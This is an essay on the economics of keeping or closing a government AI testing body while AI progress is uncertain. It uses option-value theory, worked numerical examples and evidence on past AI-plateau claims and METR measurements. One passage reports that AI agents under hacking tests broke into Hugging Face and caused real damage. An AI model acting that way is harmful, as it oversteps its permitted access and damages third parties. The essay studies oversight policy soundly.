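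If the worst plausible incident would cost $1 billion, UK AISI could hardly justify its budget this way and would have to rely on its other benefits. If an incident could cost $100 billion, either body would need to make only a small difference to justify its budget. The table can't show whether either does so, because nobody has measured how much difference testing makes. But it replaces a question nobody can answer, the total value of oversight, with one that experts could at least discuss.

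These figures again assume that a closed body would never come back. If the US could rebuild its centre after a nineteen-month gap, the official should count only the harm the centre would have prevented during the gap. The centre would then have to prevent about $56 million of harm in those nineteen months, less the cost of rebuilding. That is a harder test, equivalent to more than $200 million over six years at an even pace.

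The official should also leave out any harm that somebody else would have prevented. If UK AISI would have found the same flaw in the same model and told the developer, the American centre's contribution is smaller than its test results suggest. The same applies to UK AISI's contribution, so two governments that each relied on the other's testers could both calculate correctly and still decide to close their own centres.

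## Estimating what will be learned about AI progress, and when

The worked example assumed that by next year the official would know for certain whether rapid AI progress had resumed. Real evidence can come too late, be wrong, or make no difference to what the official does, and any of these lowers the quasi-option value (QOV). The official should therefore ask when the evidence will arrive, how often it would be right, and which results would lead them to keep the oversight body and which to close it.

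*Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi 1993) showed that the prospect of better information favors the more flexible choice only if some of the possible news is good and some is bad. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, QOV is zero, as it is for an official who has already decided to close the body or never to close it. In the worked example, the official should keep the body next year only if the chance of renewed progress is then above 30%. Evidence that could not move the official's estimate across that threshold has no value for this decision.

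The other two questions are harder, but we can check past claims that AI progress was ending against what happened next.

### Two claims that AI had hit a wall

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long argued for building larger models, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that there was no wall.

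The claim returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. This time the evidence was mostly disappointment with the product. GPT-5 came more than two years after GPT-4, and many users found it only slightly better than models they already had. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called it overhyped. In the New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked readers to consider that AI might not get much better.

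Neither claim held up for long as a claim about AI in general. In December 2024, about six weeks after the first reports, OpenAI announced o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard mathematics and coding problems. OpenAI had built it by adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. In November 2025, a little over three months after GPT-5, Google and Anthropic released Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, both clear advances.

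Later measurements suggest that progress had sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023.

METR then spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR called the estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On an index of benchmark results that Anthropic uses, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95%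 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, identifies this as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built to put many benchmarks on one scale. If these figures are right, the pace of progress at one leading company roughly doubled, starting about two months after GPT-5 had convinced people that progress was slowing.

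### How long a wrong judgement would have stood

An official who closed an oversight body because of the first claim would have had reason to regret it within about six weeks, and one who did so because of the second, within three to four months. This assumes the official followed new models and accepted a better one as proof that progress was continuing. An official who wanted proof that the pace had increased would have waited until METR's Anthropic report of November 5, 2026, fifteen months after GPT-5.

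The nineteen-month gap used earlier included a hypothetical four months for noticing a change, and the shorter delays are close to that. On those assumptions, a government that had closed its testing body in August 2025 would have noticed its mistake in December, decided to rebuild in February 2026 and had a working body again around March 2027. It would have had no testers of its own when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities.

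Two cases are a small sample, and in both the claim of a plateau was wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how long it would take to confirm a real one. Confirmation probably takes longer, because a single impressive model can refute a plateau, while the official has to infer a real one from months of little progress.

An invented example gives a sense of how long it takes to learn whether a slowdown is temporary. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it is, and that a temporary slowdown has a 30% chance each quarter of producing an obvious advance. The chance of four quiet quarters during a temporary slowdown is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The official should lower the 25% to about 19% after one quiet quarter and to about 7% after a quiet year. Press reports of disappointment in the month of a product launch are much weaker evidence than even one quiet quarter.

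### What the sceptics got right

Sutskever's remark was about pre-training, and it was largely right, but it was a mistake to conclude that AI as a whole was stalling. Companies found that simply making pre-training larger brought smaller gains, which is partly why they turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models work longer on each problem. An official who hears that progress has ended should ask which method has stopped working and what else the companies are trying.

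Gains from the newer methods could run out as well. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that task lengths were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November results show no such slowdown on the tasks where models do best, but the forecast covers another year.

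Sceptics have also been right that benchmarks make the models look more capable than they are. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. In its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

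Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the charts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks models can handle in real work are much shorter than the benchmarks imply. He says the length of task that models could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, because the company has not published equally detailed figures.

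METR and Naam can both be right, since they are measuring different kinds of work. Which measure matters more to an oversight body depends on the danger it tests for. An attack on a computer network either works or fails, so models could keep getting better at hacking while remaining poor at choosing a research direction. A plateau in judgement would therefore not be a good reason to dismiss the people who test for hacking. It would be a better reason to worry less about AI systems taking over AI research, though METR's estimate that about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up came from using AI suggests that models with weak judgement can still help a great deal.

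### How good the signals are

METR's task-length measure is probably the most widely cited signal of AI progress. In January 2026, METR wrote that its test suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Once a model passes nearly every task, a better model can't score much higher, so the line on the chart flattens even if the models keep improving. An official who saw only the chart could easily mistake this for a plateau in AI progress and might close an oversight body as a result.

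The results also became more fragile near the top of the range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the estimates depend more on analysts' choices when few tasks remain that models fail. When METR fixed one modelling mistake, its figures for recent models fell by up to 20% and those for older models changed less, so recent progress looked slower. The January update had made progress look faster. With its new set of tasks, the estimated doubling time from 2023 onwards fell from about 165 days to about 131. The new figure is within the old one's margin of error, so an official should not read much into a change of that size in either direction.

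Equal steps on the time-horizon chart aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the time a person needs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that were improving steadily would move quickly through the easy stretch and then appear to slow down. Fithian recommends reading the task lengths together with diagnostic plots that show how well the measure is working.

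According to METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the chart can also lag behind model releases or omit some models entirely, because METR has limited capacity to measure them.

In November METR added much longer tasks, which should help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from this update and concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly while becoming harder to measure. This finding is more useful to the official than a single number, because the evidence can be good enough to rule out a plateau today and still be too poor to detect one next year.

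An index such as Epoch's depends less on any one test, but it combines tests of the same kind. METR cautions that the index it used at Anthropic covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

Forecasts have moved in both directions. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the expected date of the first general AI system moved more than a decade earlier between 2020 and 2023, then back somewhat during 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, also moved his estimate to a later date in 2025. According to thezvi, many people moved their estimates earlier after METR's Anthropic report, and the measured speed-up is several months ahead of the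 scenario's schedule. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, also according to thezvi.

Forecasts are useful for setting the starting probability, but they are a poor way to detect a change, because forecasters mostly react to the same measurements that the official can read directly. Naam points out that other well-known charts often rely on METR's concept and data. If METR's chart, a forecast based on it and a newspaper article about the forecast all agree, the official has one piece of evidence, not three.

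After an eleven-week study inside Anthropic, METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back AI progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding of those obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

Incidents show what current AI systems can do but give little evidence of how fast they are improving. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The damage was real, so the break-in was hard to dismiss as a quirk of a benchmark. The same agents could still have broken in if AI progress had stopped that month, which is a reason to doubt the example's assumption that oversight is worth nothing during a plateau. A year without reported incidents is also weak evidence of safety, because serious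 incidents are rare and companies may not disclose them.

### The worked example with an unreliable signal

The effect of poor signals on the decision can be calculated with the same invented figures as before. There is a 25% chance that rapid progress resumes, and keeping the body this year costs 1. Next year it can be closed or kept, and keeping it gains 14 if progress has resumed and loses 6 if it has not.

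Suppose that next year's signal is right with probability *a*, whether or not progress has resumed. If *a* is 0.8, the signal will correctly show that progress has resumed in 25% × 0.8 = 20% of cases and wrongly show it in 75% × 0.2 = 15%. An official who gets this signal should therefore put the chance of resumption at 20/35, or about 57%. That is above 30%, so they keep the body.

In the other 65% of cases the signal points to a plateau. Progress resumes despite that signal in 25% × 0.2 = 5% of all cases, so the remaining chance of resumption is 5/65, or about 8%, and the official closes the body.

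The gain from having the signal is

QOV = 20% × 14 − 15% × 6 = 2.8 − 0.9 = 1.9

With perfect news it was 3.5. Subtracting this year's cost of 1 leaves 0.9, so keeping the body is still better than closing it now, but by much less than the earlier 2.5. For any accuracy high enough for the official to act on the signal, the formula is

QOV = 25% × *a* × 14 − 75% × (1 − *a*) × 6 = 8*a* − 4.5

Keeping the body is worthwhile only if this is more than 1, which means that *a* must be above 5.5/8, or about 0.69.

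| Accuracy of the signal | Chance that progress has resumed, if the signal is that it has | QOV | Value of keeping the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 75% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 57% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 44% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | 38% | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.55 | 29% | 0 | −1 |

If the signal's accuracy is 0.55, the official's probability stays below 30% even after a signal that progress has resumed. They would close the body whatever the signal, so QOV is zero. A signal therefore has to be noticeably more accurate than chance (0.5) to have any value here.

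In the 0.65 row of the table, QOV is 0.7, but the official should close the body because the net benefit of preservation is −0.3. Economists have confused these two quantities. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, argued that QOV could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that he had mistaken the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative, for QOV, which cannot.

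The formula also gives the value of better evidence. Raising the accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.8 to the value of keeping the body, so tests that achieve this are worth buying if they cost less than 80% of a year's budget. A majority of three independent signals, each right 80% of the time, would also be right about 90% of the time and bring QOV to about 2.7. If all three came from METR's data, they would not be independent, and QOV would stay close to 1.9.

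Real signals may be better at recognizing one state than the other. Missing a resumption causes a loss of 14 but can happen only in the 25% of cases where progress resumes, while a false alarm causes a loss of 6 and can happen in the other 75%. At equal error rates, false alarms therefore cause slightly more loss on average, so the official should worry about hype as well as complacency. If the chance of resumption were above 30%, missed resumptions would cause more.

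Delay matters less than error, at least for a cheap oversight body. Suppose perfect news arrives after two years instead of one, and the benefits come evenly over the six years. Keeping the body is then worth 1.75 instead of 2.5. Each further year of delay lowers this by another 0.75, because the body spends another year's budget in the three cases out of four where progress does not resume. Waiting is worthwhile if perfect news arrives within a little over four years, or if a signal that is right 80% of the time arrives within just under three.

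The official may have to choose between an early, poor signal and a later, better one. If the evidence would be right 70% of the time after one year and 90% after two, keeping the body and deciding after one year is worth 0.1, while deciding after two is worth about 1.1, so the second year's budget is well spent. The plateau claims of 2024 and 2025 suggest that evidence about AI progress also improves with time, since the first few months after a disappointing model were a bad time to judge.

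### When the evidence depends on the choice

The calculation so far assumes the signal will arrive whether or not the official closes the body. In the early 1980s economists debated whether option value should rest on that assumption. Conrad (1980), in *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information*, tied option value to the value of information, meaning how much better a decision-maker does by having the information. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two are distinct, although the value of information sets a bound on option value.

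The difference affects how much an official should spend on evidence. In the example with perfect news, the official should pay at most the Dixit-Pindyck value of 2.5 for the news, not the QOV of 3.5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make the general point that information is not worth acquiring if it costs more than its expected value.

Freeman, and independently Miller and Lad (1984) in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, pointed out that people can sometimes learn about an irreversible act only by doing some of it. An oil company that wants to know whether there is oil under the seabed off California has to drill exploratory wells. It would learn nothing by waiting, so the prospect of learning is a reason to start drilling.

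Fisher and Hanemann accepted this. They distinguished dependent learning, where the information comes from the development itself, from independent learning, where it comes from elsewhere, and agreed that their result about QOV did not apply to dependent learning. But they thought dependent learning was rare in conservation because people can usually find out what land is worth without clearing it, as with the wild corn. They also pointed out that even where learning requires development, a little may be enough. Freeman had assumed that any development at all would reveal everything, in which case drilling a few wells would be enough. How much development is justified depends on how quickly the returns from further exploration diminish. In the version published in 1987, they called the finding that QOV is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

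Dependent learning can also strengthen the case for waiting. Graham-Tomasi notes that in many situations people learn more by conserving, since a forest still standing can be studied. AI oversight often works this way, because a testing body produces evidence while it is open. A government may also learn by letting people use AI more widely, which would weaken the case for waiting.

The source of the evidence matters mainly if the government could rebuild the body after closing it. If closure were permanent, the government could not act on later news wherever it came from. In the earlier case where rebuilding would secure a net gain of 12, closing the body was worth 3 and keeping it 2.5, but the 3 assumes that the government would reliably hear from outsiders that progress had resumed. If the body's own tests are the only source, a government that closed it would never learn that it should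 rebuild, so closing is worth 0 and keeping the body is clearly better.

Most real cases fall in between. If outside evidence would alert the government with probability *q*, closing is worth 3*q*, leaving out the cost of false alarms. Closing beats keeping the body only if *q* is above about 0.83, so a government that would miss the change more than one time in six should keep the body.

The main kinds of evidence about AI progress would fare very differently after a closure.

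| Evidence | Who produces it | If the government closes its testing body |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of released models | METR, Epoch AI, universities | Continues |
| Tests of models that anyone can download | Anyone with enough computing power | Continues |
| Forecasts | Platforms and individual experts | Continue |
| Incidents | Victims, companies, journalists | Continue, but fewer officials could interpret them |
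| Studies inside AI companies | Companies and the investigators they invite | Continue as long as the companies allow them |
| Government tests of models before release | The testing body | End |

An official who only wants to know whether released models are improving can learn that without the oversight body, so the extra reason to keep the body doesn't apply. A government that closed it could still follow this progress. Models that the companies themselves announced disproved both plateau claims.

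The evidence on unreleased models is harder to replace. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could claim that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but that this claim fails once internal models are included. METR's reporting is consistent with this. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR's figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

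METR got that access because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. A government without its own testers would be in the same position. A government with a testing agreement could ask the company for the missing evidence, but it could not insist if the agreement was voluntary.

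The government's own tests have a similar weakness for outsiders, since the US centre's recent published assessments leave out American models. If the centre reports privately to officials, its results can still inform the decision about whether to keep it. But Congress and other governments would have to rely on public evidence and could reasonably reach a different view of whether progress had resumed.

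## Testing whether expected learning favours keeping oversight

The irreversibility effect is a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, expecting to learn more favours the more flexible option today. When those conditions fail, expecting better evidence can be a reason to close an oversight body sooner or to allow more use of AI today. Officials should therefore check the conditions before using the argument.

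### Epstein's condition

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a condition for telling which way expected learning pushes a decision. *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) describes it as a condition on an "indirect value function". For an oversight body, this function is V(*x*, *p*), the best result the official can still get next year if they kept a share *x* of the body this year and then put the chance of renewed AI progress at *p*.

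The test uses a graph of how much better off next year's official would be, at each value of *p*, for having kept slightly more of the body. If the curve bends upwards throughout, better information is a reason to keep more this year. If it bends downwards throughout, better information is a reason to keep less. If it bends both ways, the condition doesn't show which applies, and the official has to do the calculation.

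The condition works because of how news changes beliefs. An official who puts the chance at 40% today might put it at 100% or 0% next year, but the average of those figures, weighted by how likely each is, is still 40%. When the curve bends upwards, the weighted average of its values at 0% and 100% is higher than its value at 40%, so the prospect of news makes flexibility more valuable.

The earlier invented figures illustrate both cases. Keeping the oversight body costs 1 this year and 6 later, and having it is worth 20 if progress resumes. The table gives next year's value of already having the body, first if closing it is permanent and then if the government could rebuild it at once for 2.

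| Chance of resumption, as judged next year | Value of having kept the body, if it cannot be rebuilt | Value of having kept the body, if rebuilding costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 35% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 6 | 2 |
| 100% | 14 | 2 |

If the body cannot be rebuilt, the curve is flat up to 30% and then rises in a straight line, so it bends only upwards. An official who starts at 40% and expects no news values the body at 2 next year. With perfect news, the average value is 40% × 14 = 5.6. Keeping the body costs 1, which is less than either value, and learning strengthens the case for keeping it.

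If the government can rebuild the body for 2, having kept it is worth at most 2, so the curve bends upwards at 30% and flattens at 40%. Without news, the official should still keep the body, because having kept it is worth 2, which is more than 1. With perfect news, that value averages 40% × 2, or 0.8, which is less than 1. The prospect of learning is therefore the reason to close the body, wait for the news and rebuild if progress resumes.

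Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, express the same idea as the value of later information after not acting minus its value after acting. In the example, that information is worth 3.6 to an official who kept the oversight body and 4.8 to one who closed it. The difference is −1.2, so learning weakens the case for keeping the body. If the closure is permanent, later information has no value after closure and the difference cannot be negative.

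In this example, expected learning favours closing the body only if rebuilding it costs between 1 and 2.5, including whatever the government loses while the body is out of action. With the hypothetical nineteen-month gap and benefits spread evenly, that loss alone would be about 3.7, so at a 40% chance of resumption the official should keep the body. Epstein's condition therefore gives the official another reason to find out how long rebuilding would take.

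### A budget is a matter of degree

Hanemann warned that a result proved for an all-or-nothing choice can fail when the choice is a matter of degree, as an oversight budget is. Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 model leaves out intermediate levels, which they thought they could include only by making the model much more complicated.

In the example so far, half the oversight body costs half as much and does half as much good. Keeping half is worth 1.25 when keeping all of it is worth 2.5, so a partial cut is never the best choice. In practice, the body probably runs its most valuable tests first, so each extra team adds less.

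Suppose that a share *x* of the body is worth 20 × (2*x* − *x*²) if progress resumes, so half the body is worth 15 and the whole body 20. If progress has a 25% chance of resuming and cuts cannot be reversed, an official who expects no news should keep 30% of the body, while one who expects perfect news next year should keep 75%. Both should make some cuts, but expected learning more than doubles the share worth keeping.

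The irreversibility effect holds here because this year's budget affects next year only by setting a ceiling on the oversight body's size. The curve for each extra slice of the body is then flat up to some probability and rises after it, whatever the slice is worth. Results are harder to predict when this year's choice also changes what next year's choices are worth, which economists call intertemporally nonseparable benefits. For example, if staff write good tests this year, a smaller team can use them later.

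Some economists have read Epstein's condition as showing that the irreversibility effect often breaks down when benefits are nonseparable. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, found that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize, and that Epstein's condition can still be useful when benefits are nonseparable. They also found that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to accept uneven consumption over time.

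A small testing body may not follow a smooth curve. If two people do all the testing for biological risks, cutting one of them could end the work. The official would then again face an all-or-nothing choice, separately for each line of testing.

### When learning argues for less caution

The effect is most likely to fail for decisions about how much of a possibly harmful thing to use, such as how many new uses of AI to permit. In an invented example, a government sets this number in each of two periods. Permitting *e* new uses in a period brings a benefit of 30*e* − *e*²/2. The harm is *h*/2 times the square of the total number permitted over both periods, where *h* is 3 with a probability of one third and otherwise 0.

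A government that will learn nothing should permit 10 uses now and 10 later. If it will learn *h* before the second period and can withdraw uses, it should permit 18 now. If it will learn *h* but cannot withdraw uses, it should permit 15 now.

Irreversibility makes the government more careful, so it permits 15 uses instead of 18. That is still more than the 10 it would permit if it expected no news. A government that expects to learn can stop at 15 if AI turns out to be harmful, so it has less need to hold back today. Without news, it will go on to permit more uses later, and it has to allow for their harm when it decides how many to permit now.

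In this model, learning can't make the government less cautious if it would have permitted nothing more in the second period even without new information. It has no later uses to give up, so only irreversibility matters. The same question arises for greenhouse gases because emissions also build up from one period to the next, and Alistair and David Ulph examined it in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997).

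Attitudes to risk also matter. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose use may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how much. They showed that scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if "prudence" is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes uncertainty, and prudence measures how much more they save when the future becomes uncertain. A prudent person who expects important news saves more in case it is bad.

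The condition that prudence be more than twice absolute risk aversion is demanding. Economists often describe preferences with a single number, γ, which is higher for more risk-averse people. Absolute risk aversion is then γ divided by income, and prudence is (γ + 1) divided by income, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Many economic studies use values of 1 or more, so on common assumptions expected scientific progress is no reason for earlier prevention. Gollier and colleagues call the conditions under which it is a reason "quite restrictive but plausible".

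This result matters much more for restrictions on the use of AI than for an oversight budget. The US testing centre's budget is too small to make the country noticeably poorer, so an official can ignore attitudes to risk when comparing it with small benefits. Restrictions could affect the whole economy, and so could the harms they prevent.

### Two irreversible losses

In the Hells Canyon case, only building the dam was irreversible. Failing to act can also be irreversible, and Fisher and Hanemann built their 1986 model around what they call "the sin of omission rather than commission". Their example is a lake polluted by sewage. If a city builds a treatment plant and finds the lake was never in danger, it can let pollution resume, but if it waits, it may find that another species has replaced the trout and that cleaning the water will not bring them back.

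But the treatment plant also costs money that the city cannot recover. Many environmental decisions can cause irreversible losses either way, because policy costs are sunk and damage can be permanent. Charles Kolstad wrote about such irreversibilities in 1996, and Narain and Fisher (1999) analysed global warming in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*. A country that builds wind farms cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, and one that waits cannot quickly remove the carbon dioxide it has emitted.

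An official can compare the two losses by multiplying each by the chance of regretting it. In the oversight example, with a 25% chance that progress resumes and no possibility of rebuilding, closing the body loses 13 if progress resumes (20 minus the full cost of 7). Keeping it for a year loses 1 if progress does not resume. The comparison is

25% × 13 = 3.25, against 75% × 1 = 0.75

The official should keep the body. The gap of 2.5 is the value, found earlier, of keeping it. If the government could rebuild the body, it should subtract from the 13 whatever rebuilding would recover.

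The same comparison can favour lifting a restriction. Suppose that keeping a restriction for another year costs companies and their customers an unrecoverable 8, and would prevent permanent harm of 20 if progress resumes. In the quarter of cases where progress resumes, lifting the restriction is worse than keeping it by 12 (20 minus 8), or 3 on average across all cases. In the other three quarters, keeping it is worse by 8, or 6 on average across all cases. An official with these figures should keep the testing body and lift the restriction.

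Both figures in that comparison are uncertain. Much weaker evidence is enough to justify keeping restrictions that cost companies little or that guard against harm nobody could undo, such as the release of a dangerous model that people could then copy.

The case for waiting also depends on how quickly evidence arrives. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in which a planner either cuts emissions now or waits for a signal about how sensitive the climate is. Waiting lets the planner match the cuts to the signal but incurs a penalty because emissions cannot be undone. If the penalty is large enough, the planner should act now. Waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden damage favour early action.

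Evidence that AI progress has resumed may arrive quickly, but a government that has closed its testing body would have to rebuild it before it could make full use of that evidence. The official should therefore compare how quickly harm could occur with how long it would take to learn of the progress and then rebuild the body.

### Economic models of AI under learning

Economists have recently applied these ideas to AI. Their models are about how fast companies should develop or adopt AI, and none includes an oversight body that a government could close.

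Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which they call a "disaster", but nobody knows at first whether it will. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The harm grows with the technology's capabilities.

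Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever come, so the best policy is to let the least risky sectors adopt first and the others follow as confidence grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, that chance starts at 20%, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. By Bayes' rule, 20 quiet years lower the 20% to about 8%, and 40 quiet years lower it to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

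The argument for spreading a better technology more slowly is that the harm from a disaster grows as the technology improves, while a short delay gives up little by comparison when future gains are growing quickly. On this reasoning, an official who believes AI progress has permanently slowed has some reason to relax limits on its use sooner, although the effect can reverse over short periods.

The model depends on the assumption that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses AI. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead considers harms that come to light only through use. In Gans's model, the more widely AI is used in the first of two periods, the more likely regulators are to discover any harm before the second.

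Suppose, again with invented numbers, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and causes damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A regulator who cannot learn should allow AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If the regulator can learn through use and can withdraw AI afterwards, full use now is worth

1 − 4μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ)

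where μ is the chance of harm. This is positive for any chance below about 39%. Between 25% and 39%, the regulator should accept an expected loss in the first period in order to find out whether AI is safe. Delay would be a mistake, because nobody would learn anything from it.

If nobody can withdraw AI once it is in use, expecting to learn from its use makes an optimistic regulator more careful and a pessimistic one more willing to experiment. A regulator who initially sees a 20% chance of harm should allow full use if it cannot learn, but only about 69% if it learns through use. At 28%, it should allow no use if it cannot learn, but about 42% if it learns through use. These figures come from the payoff equations in the January 2024 draft because some of the draft's threshold formulas do not match them.

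Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without releasing the technology. The table shows how expected learning changes the best level of use in the first period.

| How regulators learn about harm | Use can be reversed | Use cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | More use | Less use if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Less use if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

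Which row is right depends on the harm. In a lab, testers can check whether a model helps with hacking, but they would struggle to find out how AI tutors affect students' motivation over several years. Gans points out that lab tests work poorly where people change their behaviour in response to AI.

### Limits that move with the evidence

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a company that learns about its technology privately while developing it. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how quickly. The company also wants to go further than society would, perhaps because it would not bear all of the harm. Development is irreversible because people can't forget how to build something.

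The policy that does best in the worst case, whatever the company learns, is a fixed fee for doing risky research and a hard limit on how far development can go, with no extra tax below the limit. Because the company pays nothing more for each step, it has a strong incentive to stop if it receives bad news. The limit protects society if the company becomes just confident enough to continue when the regulator, knowing the same facts, would stop.

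Without a hard limit, the worst case is often a long quiet period in which the company grows steadily more confident in a technology that is in fact dangerous. In some versions of the model, the outcome for society can be arbitrarily bad. Quiet years are a good reason to allow more in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but here they can also lead a company to go too far, because it gives the remaining danger less weight than society does.

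If the regulator is also learning, the best limit loosens as the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe and tightens as the regulator becomes more worried. Koh and Sanguanmoo say this shows why expertise is important in regulation.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both through use and through the passage of time. Scaling up a technology can teach people about it but may lock in harm, while waiting can also teach them something but delays the benefits. The policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a company may scale up in each period and changes with the regulator's evidence. If a company goes more slowly than the cap allows, society is at least as well off, because the company has kept the option of stopping.

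The speed limit is also the only policy of this kind that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, at least when there are finitely many possible levels of technology. This matters for AI because a government that announced a ten-year limit would face pressure to change it at every step. The model also includes the possibility that slower scaling gives time for laws, safety research or other protections.

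Koh and Sanguanmoo do not conclude that governments should impose a limit now. In the June 2, 2026 version of their paper, they write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The evidence behind a limit can therefore change quickly, though one break-in does not show that the letter was right.

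### What carries over to an oversight body

In all of these models the regulator learns for free, either over time or through use, without having to hire staff or negotiate access. The models therefore can't show how much an official should spend on a testing body, or whether outside groups such as METR could supply enough of the same knowledge.

They do show how much a good policy depends on the regulator's knowledge. In the 2024 paper, if the regulator learns nothing, the moving limit becomes a fixed one. A government that closed its testing body and had no other good source of evidence would be in roughly that position. Its limits would reflect what it knew when the body closed, so they might be too loose if AI became more dangerous and too strict if it proved safe. Companies that want lighter rules therefore have a reason to support keeping the testers, since a regulator that keeps learning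 can loosen its limits when the evidence allows.

Gans's argument for faster adoption also depends on somebody noticing the harm and acting on it. Victims will report some harms, but it may take experts to tell whether an AI system caused a cyberattack, and the government needs a way to restrict the system afterwards. An official who uses Gans's model to justify lifting restrictions should be more reluctant to cut the capacity to detect a mistake.

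A testing body also makes it possible to learn in the lab. Gans thinks making lab tests more precise would be a promising policy direction, because they may be the cheapest way to learn. If use cannot be reversed, an optimistic regulator has a reason to wait for lab results before allowing full use. Lab tests would be much less useful for harms that appear only after millions of people have changed their habits.

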